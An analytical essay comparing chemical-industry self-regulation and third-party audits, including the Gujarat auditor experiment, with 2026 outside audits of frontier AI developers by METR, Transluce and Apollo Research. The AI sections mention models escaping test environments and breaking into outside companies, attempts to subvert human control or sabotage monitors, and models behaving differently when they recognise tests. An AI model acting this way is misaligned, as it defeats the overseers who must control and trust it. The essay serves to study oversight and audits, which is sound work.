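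The code was also a poor substitute in the meantime. In 2003 Congress's auditors reviewed the chemical industry's voluntary efforts and concluded that nobody knew how well prepared its plants were. Most plants with large stocks of dangerous chemicals did not belong to ACC members. At members' plants, the outside checkers confirmed that the company had carried out its plan, but not that the plan was good enough.

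Critics of AI make much the same complaint about delay. Trump opposes federal legislation, and Duball describes the Joint Commitment as a stopgap. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability and regulation will reduce the risks. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted in New Vision, asks who will punish a company that fails to comply. But he thinks such codes "cannot simply be brushed aside" once calls for regulation grow louder.

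The chemical industry's history partly supports both sides. The Security Code shaped the later rules, but it took an act of Congress to impose security requirements on plants whose owners had never signed it. Congress let the federal programme expire in July 2023, and security at many of those plants became voluntary again.

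## What outside certification changed in the chemical industry

From 2005, each member of the ACC had to hire an outside auditor to examine how it managed safety and pollution, and the association could remove members that failed to get certified. This addressed the most obvious weakness of the original programme. Economists have found no clear effect on members' pollution or accidents, but the data are too limited to rule one out. An experiment in India that changed who chose and paid the auditors suggests that the ACC's programme may have lacked auditors who were independent of the companies they audited.

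### Why the ACC brought in auditors

About 60 per cent of members took part in the peer reviews of the 1990s, which were voluntary, so a company with something to hide could stay away. According to Vidovic and colleagues, the reviews were not audits and did not identify breaches of the law or the level of emissions at a plant. Von Knebel notes that the results were not routinely made public, so outsiders learned little even about the companies that volunteered.

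Phillips gives several reasons for the change in 2002 besides the law having caught up with the code. Members' performance had levelled off in some areas, and the programme fitted poorly with how companies ran the rest of their business. Few people outside the industry recognised or supported it, which led to calls for independent oversight.

Members argued fiercely about certification. National associations in 52 countries ran Responsible Care, and none of the other associations required certification. Some members feared that the programme would become a paperwork exercise and lose its ethical purpose, while others argued that management systems had not been shown to improve performance. The industry was also in a downturn, and no company wanted another audit. Most members expected certification to improve performance and bring the programme closer to what customers asked for.

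### One certification cycle

A company first chooses between two standards. The Responsible Care Management System (RCMS) covers only the American Chemistry Council's (ACC's) own requirements. RC14001 combines them with ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that many customers wanted their suppliers to meet, so a company that passes gets two certificates from one audit. Daniel Roczniak, who managed certification at the ACC, explained in *Quality Digest* in 2005 that RC14001 adds health, safety and security wherever ISO 14001 mentions the environment. It also has 27 further requirements, such as assessing the risks of transport routes and finding out whether customers can handle a product safely. The ACC's *Responsible Care® 14001 Technical Specification* (2005) is 24 pages long, including 12 pages of requirements that auditors check.

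The company then picks an approved auditor and pays for the audit. To audit against RC14001, a firm had to be accredited for ISO 14001 already, and then had to carry out an audit while the national accreditation board watched. Individual auditors had to take a course and pass a test. By 2006, ACC members could choose from more than a dozen approved audit firms.

The audit covers the company's headquarters and a sample of its sites. Under the rule von Knebel quotes from the trade press, auditors must visit at least six sites if a company has 26 to 40, and at least eight if it has more than 40. Sampling is a sensible way to learn whether the plants use head office's procedures, but it is poor at finding a single dangerous plant. If one of a company's 40 sites is badly run and the auditors pick six at random, they will miss the bad one 85 per cent of the time.

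At each site, the auditors check whether the company has a working management system. Both standards follow a "plan-do-check-act" cycle, in which a company sets goals, puts procedures in place, checks whether they are working and corrects what isn't. The auditors might ask whether the plant investigates its incidents and acts on the causes. A company has to show progress towards better performance, but neither standard limits emissions. A plant could therefore pollute heavily and still pass if it had goals, tracked them and responded when it fell short. An outcome audit, by contrast, would measure the plant's emissions and compare them with a limit.

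As in similar audits, a company with a serious gap in its system has to correct it before it gets the certificate. Several companies invited local residents to watch all or part of the audit, and some auditors asked residents' advisory panels how well the company kept its neighbours informed. The certificate lasts three years. Under RC14001, auditors also make shorter surveillance visits during that time, and then the cycle starts again. Members went through the first round between 2005 and 2007 and the second between 2008 and 2010. Early in the first round, Phillips reported that auditors had certified more than 50 headquarters and about 100 sites, and the ACC expected to reach about 300 sites by the end of 2007.

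The 2002 reforms also required each member to publish its safety and environmental performance figures on the ACC's website. Any change in members' behaviour after 2005 could therefore be due to the audits, the published figures or both.

### Whether plants polluted less

The main study of certification and pollution, which Vidovic and colleagues published in 2019, covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in emissions among non-members from the change among members, so anything that affects both groups equally, such as a new law, cancels out. The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without certification. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on a plant's emissions. The result held in various models, including some that used instrumental variables to account for members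 having chosen to join.

A May 2013 draft of the same study reported a reduction. Li and colleagues (2014) cite that draft as evidence that certification cut emissions, and conclude that outside audits can help where self-regulation has been failing. But Vidovic and colleagues had marked the draft as preliminary, and its figures show why the reported reduction later disappeared. The table gives the average amount of toxic chemicals that a plant released into the air each year.

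| Group | Before 2005 | From 2005 | Fall in pounds | Fall in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' plants | 150,000 pounds | 100,000 pounds | 50,000 | 33 |
| Non-members' plants | 64,000 pounds | 48,000 pounds | 16,000 | 25 |

Members' average emissions fell by about 31,000 pounds more than non-members' (using the draft's unrounded figures), a statistically significant difference. But roughly two-thirds of this apparent benefit comes from members having started with far more pollution to cut. If they had managed only the same 25 per cent cut as non-members, their average would still have fallen by about 37,500 pounds, 21,500 more than the non-members' did.

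The draft also compared proportional changes, using logarithms so that a few very large plants would not dominate the result. Emissions fell by about 28 per cent at members' plants and 26 per cent at the others, and the difference was not significant. With control variables added, the effect was still significant in pounds and close to zero in percentages. The percentages are the fairer comparison because, if a new regulation had made every plant in the country cut its emissions by a quarter, a comparison in pounds would have made certification look successful.

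The May draft also failed to correct for members having chosen to join. In a second draft, from December 2013, Vidovic and colleagues predicted a firm's membership partly from facts about its other plants, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had done for the earlier period. They therefore had to leave out firms with a single plant. They also dropped plants that had moved between member and non-member firms, and the sample shrank from 4,169 plants to 935. The estimated reduction fell to about 28,000 pounds and was now significant only at the 10 per cent level, while the proportional estimate was a slight increase that was not significant.

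One of the December models still showed a significant reduction with instrumental variables, but the estimate is not believable because it implies that certification cut emissions by about seven million pounds per plant in 2005. Members' plants emitted an average of about 162,000 pounds a year over the whole period. Vidovic and colleagues concluded that they had no robust evidence of a reduction. The paper by Li and colleagues, which shares two of its three authors with the December draft, is dated five months later but still cites the May result. The 2019 version is the better source on what certification did to pollution.

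The December draft contains one hint of a delayed benefit. Relative to non-members' emissions, members' emissions were about a fifth lower in 2009 and 2010 than in 2005. Companies may have needed a few years to get their new systems working, but 2009 and 2010 were also years of recession and its aftermath. If demand fell more for the basic chemicals that many members produce than for other chemicals, lower output would have caused the same gap even if certification had no effect.

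### Whether plants had fewer accidents

Li and colleagues applied the same method to the serious workplace accidents that companies must report by law. Using 21,741 yearly observations from 1,460 plants between 1995 and 2010, they found no significant effect of certification. The result was the same when they corrected for members' decision to join, and when they looked only at fatal accidents or only at accidents that involved process safety or breaches related to the codes.

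The data contain only 150 accidents, despite the large number of observations, and 55 of them happened at members' plants. Members had 32 accidents in the ten years before 2005 and 23 in the six years from 2005, or 3.2 and 3.8 a year. Non-members averaged 5.9 and 6.0 a year over the same periods. With so few accidents, one bad year can change the result. For example, certification seemed to reduce accidents in 2010 in one version of the analysis and to increase them in another.

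Government inspectors, who can punish plants, look more effective than hired auditors in the same data. Plants had significantly fewer accidents after the federal workplace safety agency inspected or fined them. But the comparison is biased in the inspectors' favor, because an accident is itself a reason for an inspection. Serious accidents are rare, so a plant that has just had one will probably go some years without another whatever the inspectors do.

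### Reasons for the lack of an effect

The tests may have been too weak to detect an effect. A member's plant had about a 0.8 per cent chance of a serious accident in any year, and within the margin of error that Li and colleagues report, certification could have halved that chance or raised it by three-quarters. The pollution estimates are more precise, but the margin of error in the December draft still runs from a 12 per cent reduction to a 26 per cent increase. The draft therefore couldn't rule out a 10 per cent cut in toxic emissions, which would make a programme well worth having.

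The researchers' definition of certification also made an effect harder to find. They counted every plant of a member firm as certified from 2005, although auditors visited only a sample of sites and some companies did not finish until 2007. Members had also known since 2002 that auditors were coming, so some may have improved before 2005, which would make the later change look smaller. Plants also calculate their own TRI figures, so a company that improved its record-keeping to satisfy an auditor might have found more emissions to report.

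Li and colleagues say the ACC refused to supply the missing membership records for 2002 to 2004, despite repeated calls and emails. Those records would have removed one uncertainty. The refusal is odd for an organisation that had adopted certification partly to win public confidence.

Li and colleagues' suggestion that non-members had caught up is plausible for accidents, where the early programme had seemed to help and the easy improvements may already have been made. It is less plausible for pollution. Emissions fell across the whole industry, by more than half at a typical plant between 1996 and 2010, but members' plants released more than other plants throughout. Members' plants also tended to be larger, but it is hard to believe that they had nothing left to cut.

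Another possibility is that auditors were checking the wrong thing, since a company can have excellent procedures for setting environmental goals and still set modest ones. But research on ISO 14001, the model for Responsible Care certification, suggests this can't be the whole explanation. Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies, by Potoski and Prakash (2005) and by Toffel (2006), in which certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones, even though ISO 14001, like Responsible Care, sets no emission limits. A third study, by King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), found no link between certification and lower emissions.

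ISO 14001 certification is voluntary, so it may attract companies that already intend to improve, but the ACC required it of all members, including those that had argued against it. Members chose their own auditors from an approved list, and a reluctant company had good reason to look for the least demanding one.

### The auditor experiment in Gujarat

Nobody has tested whether ACC members shopped around for lenient auditors. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment on the same kind of arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, a court order there has required the most polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator.

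The system had strict rules. Audit teams had to renew their licence every two years, no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose the licence. But everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

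The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half continued to hire their own auditors. For the rest, Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned to a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks, and took them again.
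- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also rechecked some of the plants that had hired their own auditors, and found that those auditors had been making up results. The auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

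The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants where the central fund paid it than at the plants that had hired it directly. Better auditors signing up for better pay therefore can't explain the improvement.

The plants with assigned auditors responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mostly because they were releasing less into the water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

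Penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator rarely took severe action against a plant slightly over the limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or had its power cut off in over 70 per cent of cases. An honest report therefore exposed a very dirty plant to much heavier penalties than a slightly dirty one.

Both groups had compulsory outside audits by licensed auditors, so the existence of an audit can't explain the difference between them. The groups differed in whether an auditor stood to gain or lose by telling the truth. In the ordinary system, an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client, and one with a reputation for leniency could expect more work. Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because they introduced most of them together. One clue that pay mattered is that auditors'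 pollution readings jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their fees. But higher pay alone would probably have done little, because an auditor whom nobody rechecks can take the extra money and keep reporting as before.

The study persuaded the regulator to revise its audit scheme. According to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the study, the revised scheme of January 2015 provided for random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors.

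This lesson applies less directly to Responsible Care, because auditors in Gujarat were falsifying measurements and there is no evidence that the ACC's auditors did so. Some of the ACC's auditors worked for large international firms with reputations to lose, such as Lloyd's Register and Underwriters Laboratories. But the ACC's members, much like the plants that hired their own auditors, could choose who examined them and paid for the work.

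The ACC could have copied most of the Gujarat reforms quite easily. It already approved the audit firms and collected dues from its members, so it could have assigned the auditors and paid them from a common fund. That would have removed the temptation to please the client. But the audits would not have shown how much a plant polluted, because even an honest auditor reports only on what the standard covers. In Gujarat, the auditors measured pollution against a legal limit and sent the results to a regulator that could shut a plant down. Without that limit and that regulator, more truthful reports might have changed very little.

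## How outside audits of AI developers compare

The chemical industry's experience suggests asking five questions about any outside audit: who chooses the auditor, who pays, what the auditor examines, what the public gets to read, and what happens after a bad finding. By late 2026, the best audits of frontier AI developers had improved on those of the American Chemistry Council (ACC) because some of the auditors took no fee from the company and published their own reports. But the company still chose its auditor, and a bad finding had no set consequence.

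The table covers the main audit arrangements. METR and Transluce are non-profit research groups that study how AI models behave. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, with the same structure as the environmental standard ISO 14001.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor examines | What the public can read | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
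| METR at Anthropic (October 2026) | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic gives free use of its models | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | METR's reports, after redactions but with no veto | No set consequence |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors (November 2026) | OpenAI | METR and Transluce take no fee | A scope agreed with each assessor | The assessors' reports, after redactions and possible delays | Transluce's full findings go to a board committee |
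| Joint Commitment (September 2026) | Each company | Each company | Whether the company's own controls work | Not set out | No stated penalty |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company, from accredited firms | The company | The company's procedures for managing AI | The certificate, but not the full audit report | The company corrects serious gaps or loses the certificate |

### Choosing and paying the auditor

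Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company arranged this because it can't publish safety evidence that would help criminals or competitors, but an outsider can read that evidence and report a reasoned conclusion. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

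Anthropic says an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence. It is funded by donations, and it reports that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from people who work at frontier developers. A METR evaluator who criticises Anthropic therefore has no fee to lose, unlike the auditors in Gujarat whom the plants hired directly. METR does, however, accept a lot of free use of AI companies' models.

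METR could lose its access to Anthropic, which invited it in and could end the arrangement. Because METR studies AI companies from the inside, it has reason to stay on good terms with them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes flatly that it is not, partly for this reason. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw. METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND. That money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

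Gyges is right about authority. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but an AI developer can send its evaluators away, which a bank can't do with its supervisors. Gyges's charge that the evaluators and developers are friends is weaker. Friendship should lead to lenient reviews, but a month after Gyges wrote, METR published one that was far from lenient.

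OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether models covertly work against their developers) and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal workings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its agreement in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Security screening is reasonable, but a company could also use its power of approval to keep out critics.

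Goodfire barely counts as an auditor, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*) thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

No AI developer has adopted random assignment or independent rechecks, two of the changes that Duflo and colleagues made in Gujarat. Hiring several evaluators partly substitutes for rechecks. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce will all study misaligned behaviour at OpenAI, so readers would know to ask why if one found little wrong and another found a lot. This is weaker than a recheck because each group will see different evidence, whereas the engineering colleges in Gujarat measured the same chimneys again.

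### What the auditors get to see

In September Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI, but Transluce says it isn't getting anything comparable. Its pilot runs for six weeks from early December and covers a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and some of OpenAI's unpublished alignment tests. It can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

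Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This makes the channel risky for an employee who wants to report a problem quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

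An audit with a narrow scope can still be good, because a small team may learn more from one training run than from a review of the whole company. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and it will see earlier versions of the model and OpenAI's monitoring records. But OpenAI helped choose what METR would examine, whereas in Responsible Care a general rule fixed how many sites the auditors had to visit.

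Outside evaluators have good reason to work inside the company. They used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also comes from the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model, and evaluators can't learn about those by questioning the model.

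The Joint Commitment calls for an outside auditor or evaluator, but nobody has said how much that auditor must see. Anthropic mentions the pledge when it announces METR's access, and OpenAI presents its four pilots as a way of keeping it, according to Mowshowitz. If any pilot counts, the clause requires very little. The companies promised controls to stop their models from hacking other systems, but Transluce will assess tests for deception and manipulation. METR's planned test of OpenAI's monitoring is closer to what they promised.

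At OpenAI, a board committee could matter more than the auditors because it has some authority over the company. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes about access or redactions there. The committee will therefore read evidence that the public can't, though outsiders may never learn what it does with that evidence.

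ISO/IEC 42001 certification is the outside audit most like Responsible Care certification. A company chooses and pays an accredited firm, which checks that it has policies for AI, assesses its risks, audits itself and corrects its mistakes. The certificate lasts three years, with shorter checks in between. Amazon and Microsoft have certificates for particular AI services. Anthropic announced its own in January 2025, more than a year before its models broke into three outside companies during testing. The standard doesn't directly cover that kind of failure, because it sets no limit on how often a model may escape from a test environment, much as Responsible Care set no limit on emissions. Given the chemical industry's disappointing results, a customer should treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence that the company is organised, and as weak evidence that its models are safe.

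### What redactions leave out

In its most detailed work at Anthropic, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and drew on some fifteen interviews and internal data on computing, headcount and use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

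Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

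That last right matters a lot because readers who know that most of the evidence is missing can treat the result as METR's expert judgement, instead of taking it for the whole case as they would if the report were silently edited. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can also publish without facing a veto. Anthropic describes its remaining right as one to make narrow redactions, but in this assessment it could remove any non-public information. The work had begun in August, two months before the new terms, so later reports will be a fairer test of how narrow the redactions are.

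OpenAI's assessors face some tighter limits. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public would not learn of any alarming finding about those models, though the board committee would. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI can request a delay before publication and redactions of confidential information, but it can't request redactions just because a finding is unfavourable.

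An auditor who reads private documents can at least check whether the company's public account summarizes them fairly. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate, but only an insider or an auditor could have known how close the estimate was to two.

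### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July, the most capable of which it used only internally. The section on misalignment argues that a catastrophe is unlikely because the models probably have little ability to act covertly, a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all its behaviour without anyone noticing, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave.

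METR's best guess, given by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The reviewers put much less trust in the alignment training and the safeguards, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

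The reason the risk is low matters as much as the finding itself. If the models are safe because they can't do very much, the finding stops being reassuring as they improve, whereas safety that came from good training might well carry over to the next model.

METR's doubt about its own methods further weakens the reassurance from its agreement with Anthropic. If METR would probably have called the risk low even if it were somewhat higher, its agreement is weak evidence that the risk is low, like a certificate that careless firms earn almost as often as careful ones.

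METR did this review before it had employee-like access. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Anthropic did neither, and METR made small changes after Anthropic commented but kept all its conclusions. METR therefore publicly called Anthropic's safety argument inadequate with Anthropic's permission. This is good evidence that Anthropic tolerated criticism in October 2026. It's much weaker evidence that METR had any power, because a company is most tempted to use a veto when the findings are worst, and METR had agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion.

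METR (2026) had disagreed in much the same way in its May review of Anthropic's February argument that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the argument relied on a staff survey. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence about the model. It published its original review beside an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The old chemical programme had nobody who could have prompted even a correction.

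The third disagreement had more at stake. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again accepted that the risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so it may have decided independently of METR.

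In all three reviews, METR accepted that the risk was low but disputed other points. Nobody yet knows how a developer would react if its auditor concluded that a model was too dangerous to use. Since October, METR has been able to publish such a conclusion about Anthropic without permission, but Anthropic would have no duty to act on it.

### Proposed standards and the case against them

These audits are hard to compare because each follows terms that one company negotiated with one evaluator. Several groups have proposed common rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the conditions evaluators work under, and Transluce will use it to document its own working conditions in its final report. If every evaluator did the same, readers could easily see which ones had to accept a veto.

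AVERI, an institute founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in January 2026. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Levels like these would be more precise than the word "certified", which can describe anything from a thorough inspection to a reading of the company's paperwork. The 2026 audits would probably rank towards the lower end, because the evaluators depended heavily on what the company agreed to show them.

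Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) focuses on what auditors should test. It proposes that a developer make specific safety claims, and that an evaluator try to verify or falsify each one and publish the result. Apollo's four-month pilot at OpenAI, with a team of six, works roughly this way. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will examine whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke them into trying, whether they have tried during OpenAI's internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

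Specific claims make it easier to prove a company wrong. If a company claims that no model has tried to sabotage its monitor during internal use, a single clear record of an attempt would refute it. Confirming the claim is much harder, because the evaluator would need to know that the records were complete and that nobody had overlooked a well-disguised attempt.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, worries that the talk of auditing has come too early. She argues that an auditor needs a definite claim and an accepted way of checking it, but companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine its developers. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but a model may simply have learned in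 training to do well on them. If evaluators rely on private judgement instead, nobody else can examine that judgement and turn it into a standard, so she wants companies to publish much more of the underlying evidence. EconoTimes reported a related point from Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, who said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

Cotra's objection is strong against any certificate that declares a model safe from catastrophe. It is much weaker against audits of facts that can be checked today, such as whether a test environment is cut off from the internet, whether monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and whether the company disclosed all the incidents it knew about. Checks like these would have been useful before the break-ins of 2026.

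### Three years is too long for a model

A chemical plant may keep the same reactors and storage tanks for decades, so an auditor can learn a good deal about what the plant will be like two years later. The ACC could therefore reasonably issue a certificate for three years.

AI models change much faster, so audit findings go out of date quickly. METR's October review appeared fourteen weeks after the date to which Anthropic's report applied, and Anthropic had released another model in the meantime. If the company is progressing at twice its earlier rate, a three-year certificate issued today would have to cover as much progress as used to take six years. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its argument that dangerous abilities or tendencies may appear suddenly as models grow, so an auditor can't safely assume that the next model will be only a slightly better version of the last.

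Auditors could certify the company instead of the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a step toward this. METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a four-week period, using the most capable internal models each company had at the time. Repeating the assessment every few months would track changes at the companies without requiring a full audit of each model before anyone could use it.

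A certificate for procedures could last longer still, because a company may keep the same review process through several generations of models. But the auditor would then be checking a management system, and audits of that kind had no detectable effect on chemical plants. Tests of a model give more direct evidence of danger, but their results go out of date much sooner. A sensible scheme would use both, with a lasting approval of the developer's procedures and a fresh assessment whenever a model becomes substantially more capable. Embedded assessors are well placed to make those fresh assessments because they are already working inside the company, although pilots of six weeks or four months are too short for this.

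### No meter for catastrophe

The auditors in Gujarat could measure the concentration of particles in a chimney and compare it with a legal limit. Nobody can yet measure a model's propensity to cause a catastrophe that directly, so testers put the model in many situations and count how often it misbehaves.

For rare failures, counting is a poor method even when everything goes well. Suppose an auditor runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no serious failure. The true failure rate, p, could still be above zero, because a model with a low rate may pass every test by luck. The chance of that is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 10,000 times. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the tests leave reasonably open:

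(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000

Even if the auditor's tests find no failures, the developer's agents could still fail seriously about 300 times in a million similar tasks. To bring that figure down to three, the auditor would need to run about a million tests without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful. *calibrating alignment evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks what a 97 per cent pass rate on a safety benchmark establishes. That rate doesn't show how often the model would fail under slightly different conditions, or how small a degree of misalignment the benchmark could detect. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do.

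The chemical industry had a similar problem, because nobody could tell from emissions figures how likely a plant was to have a disaster like Bhopal. But engineers knew a lot about what causes such disasters, so an inspector who found a large tank of toxic gas with a broken cooling system could call the plant dangerous without statistics. AI auditors can look for some similar hazards, such as a test environment with an open route to the internet, but they have no comparable list of the faults inside a model that would make it dangerous.

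Incident counts are probably the closest equivalent to emissions data that an AI auditor could collect soon. METR could ask how many times per million test runs a model got around a restriction, and compare that rate between versions of a model or between companies. OpenAI has already agreed to show METR monitoring records for one training run. But a developer with good monitoring will find more incidents than one that hardly looks, just as careful record-keeping may have made some ACC members appear dirtier than they were. The auditor would have to test the monitoring first, for instance by planting violations and measuring the share the company caught.

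## Why expulsion is rare and what makes a penalty credible

An audit can't change much if a company loses nothing by failing it. The heaviest penalty a trade association can impose is usually expulsion, and when the first studies appeared, the ACC had never expelled a member for violating Responsible Care. Failing certification became grounds for removal in 2003, but there is no sign that the ACC has announced any removals since. The chemical distributors' association did expel members, so associations can do it if they want to. But the threat of expulsion is often too weak to make compliance worth the cost, and the self-regulators with real power have mostly had the backing of a government agency.

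### The ACC's record

At first, only a consultant hired to add up the results knew how each ACC member had scored. Nash reports that in 1996 the board set a deadline of the end of 1999 for putting every practice in place, and let one of its committees see which companies were lagging. In June 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and send them the ranking. Executives near the bottom would have been embarrassed in front of their competitors, but their neighbours and customers would not have known the rankings. Some firms reportedly resigned under pressure to improve, though the ACC said it had expelled nobody.

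The 2003 rule, which von Knebel quotes, made failure to complete certification on time "grounds for a company's removal from ACC". That wording allows removal without requiring it. Members must still pass their audits on a set timetable, according to the American Chemistry Council's (ACC's) *Responsible Care Management System*. The ACC publicises new arrivals, and in June it announced that its board had approved five new members and two partner companies (American Chemistry Council, 2026). There is no known announcement of a removal, though the ACC could have removed a company quietly or let it resign first.

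In 2012, twenty-one state legislators asked the ACC to expel Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL Industrial Products, the main makers of brominated flame retardants, accusing them of using "dirty and deceptive" practices to defeat state bills. The ACC replied that Responsible Care was "primarily an industry performance measurement and reporting initiative" (Johnson 2012, *Legislators Urge ACC To Expel Flame Retardant Firms*). Yet every member had signed a principle about working with government on responsible laws.

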